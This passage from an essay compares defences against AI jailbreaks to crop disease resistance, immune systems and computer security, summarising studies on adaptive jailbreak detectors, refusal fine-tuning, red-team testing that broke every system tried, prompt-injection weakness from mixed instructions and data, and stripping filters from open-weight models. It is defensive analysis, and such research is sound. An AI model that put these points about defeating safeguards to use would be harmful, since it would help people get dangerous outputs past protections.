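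Other designs imitate particular parts of the immune system. *From static to adaptive* (2025) detects jailbreaks using a memory of earlier cases. One component, modelled on cells that capture pathogens, simulates an answer to the request. Another, modelled on cells that direct the immune response, checks whether that answer is safe. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) treats jailbreaks as pathogens and learned refusals as antibodies. When its detector catches an attack, the system stores the request with a refusal and uses the stored pairs to fine-tune the model. The fine-tuning also includes ordinary questions so that the model doesn't start refusing everything.

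A plant has no antibodies and can't acquire a new resistance gene during an infection. A model with fixed weights and a fixed filter is therefore more like a plant than an animal. The crop comparison is less useful for a system that learns from attacks, although such a system can learn only from the attacks it detects.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, also take immunity as their model and propose that safety and capability should develop together, with simulated attacks and repeated checks at every upgrade. They state two limits of the comparison. Living things can tolerate individual failures, while an advanced AI system might make an irreversible, catastrophic mistake. Their proposal also improves one continuing system, whereas evolution works through competition in a population, where the losers die out.

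Crops can tolerate more failure than AI safeguards can. A farmer can lose 5% of a field and still have a good harvest, but a filter that stops 95% of attempts to get instructions for a serious weapon is inadequate if even one person gets working instructions.

Williams-King and colleagues compare safety training with computer security instead, and draw six lessons. One is that when programs fail to keep data separate from instructions, an attacker can supply data that the computer treats as a command. Chat models have the same weakness because they receive the operator's instructions and the user's text together. Another lesson is that defenders fall behind because new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. They also compare safety training with the internet's routing system, whose designers didn't build it for security, so later fixes left gaps.

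Its preferred solution is to remove a whole class of weakness rather than repair each instance. Some programming languages prevent many memory errors by design, just as *mlo* removes the need to recognise each new mildew strain. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find similarly principled defences for chat models. AISI's testers still broke every system they tried, which fits the prediction. But some models took far longer to break than before, so ordinary improvements can still make attacks much harder.

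Computer security is a better guide than crop disease to how attackers behave, because security researchers already assume intelligent opponents who search for weaknesses, share what they find and return after a repair. Anyone using the crop comparison has to add those assumptions.

### When to use the crop comparison

The crop comparison is most useful for a filter on a hosted model. It helps us ask exactly what the filter recognises and whether an attacker can change that without spoiling the model's answer. Plant pathologists have measured the equivalents in crops over decades and across whole countries, while most tests of AI safeguards last days or weeks.

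The comparison also encourages defenders to watch the attacker as well as the defence. Wang and colleagues could connect changes in rice blast to the resistance genes in the fields because researchers had kept samples since 1959. An AI company could keep similar records of attempted attacks and look for new methods before they become common. These records would miss attempts the company didn't notice, much as a survey of diseased plants misses infections that nobody samples.

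The comparison can suggest the wrong remedy for open-weight models. Adding more resistance genes to a plant helps because the pathogen can't remove them. But someone who has a model's weights can run it without any filters, so adding more filters does nothing, and training in another kind of refusal helps only if it is hard to edit out.
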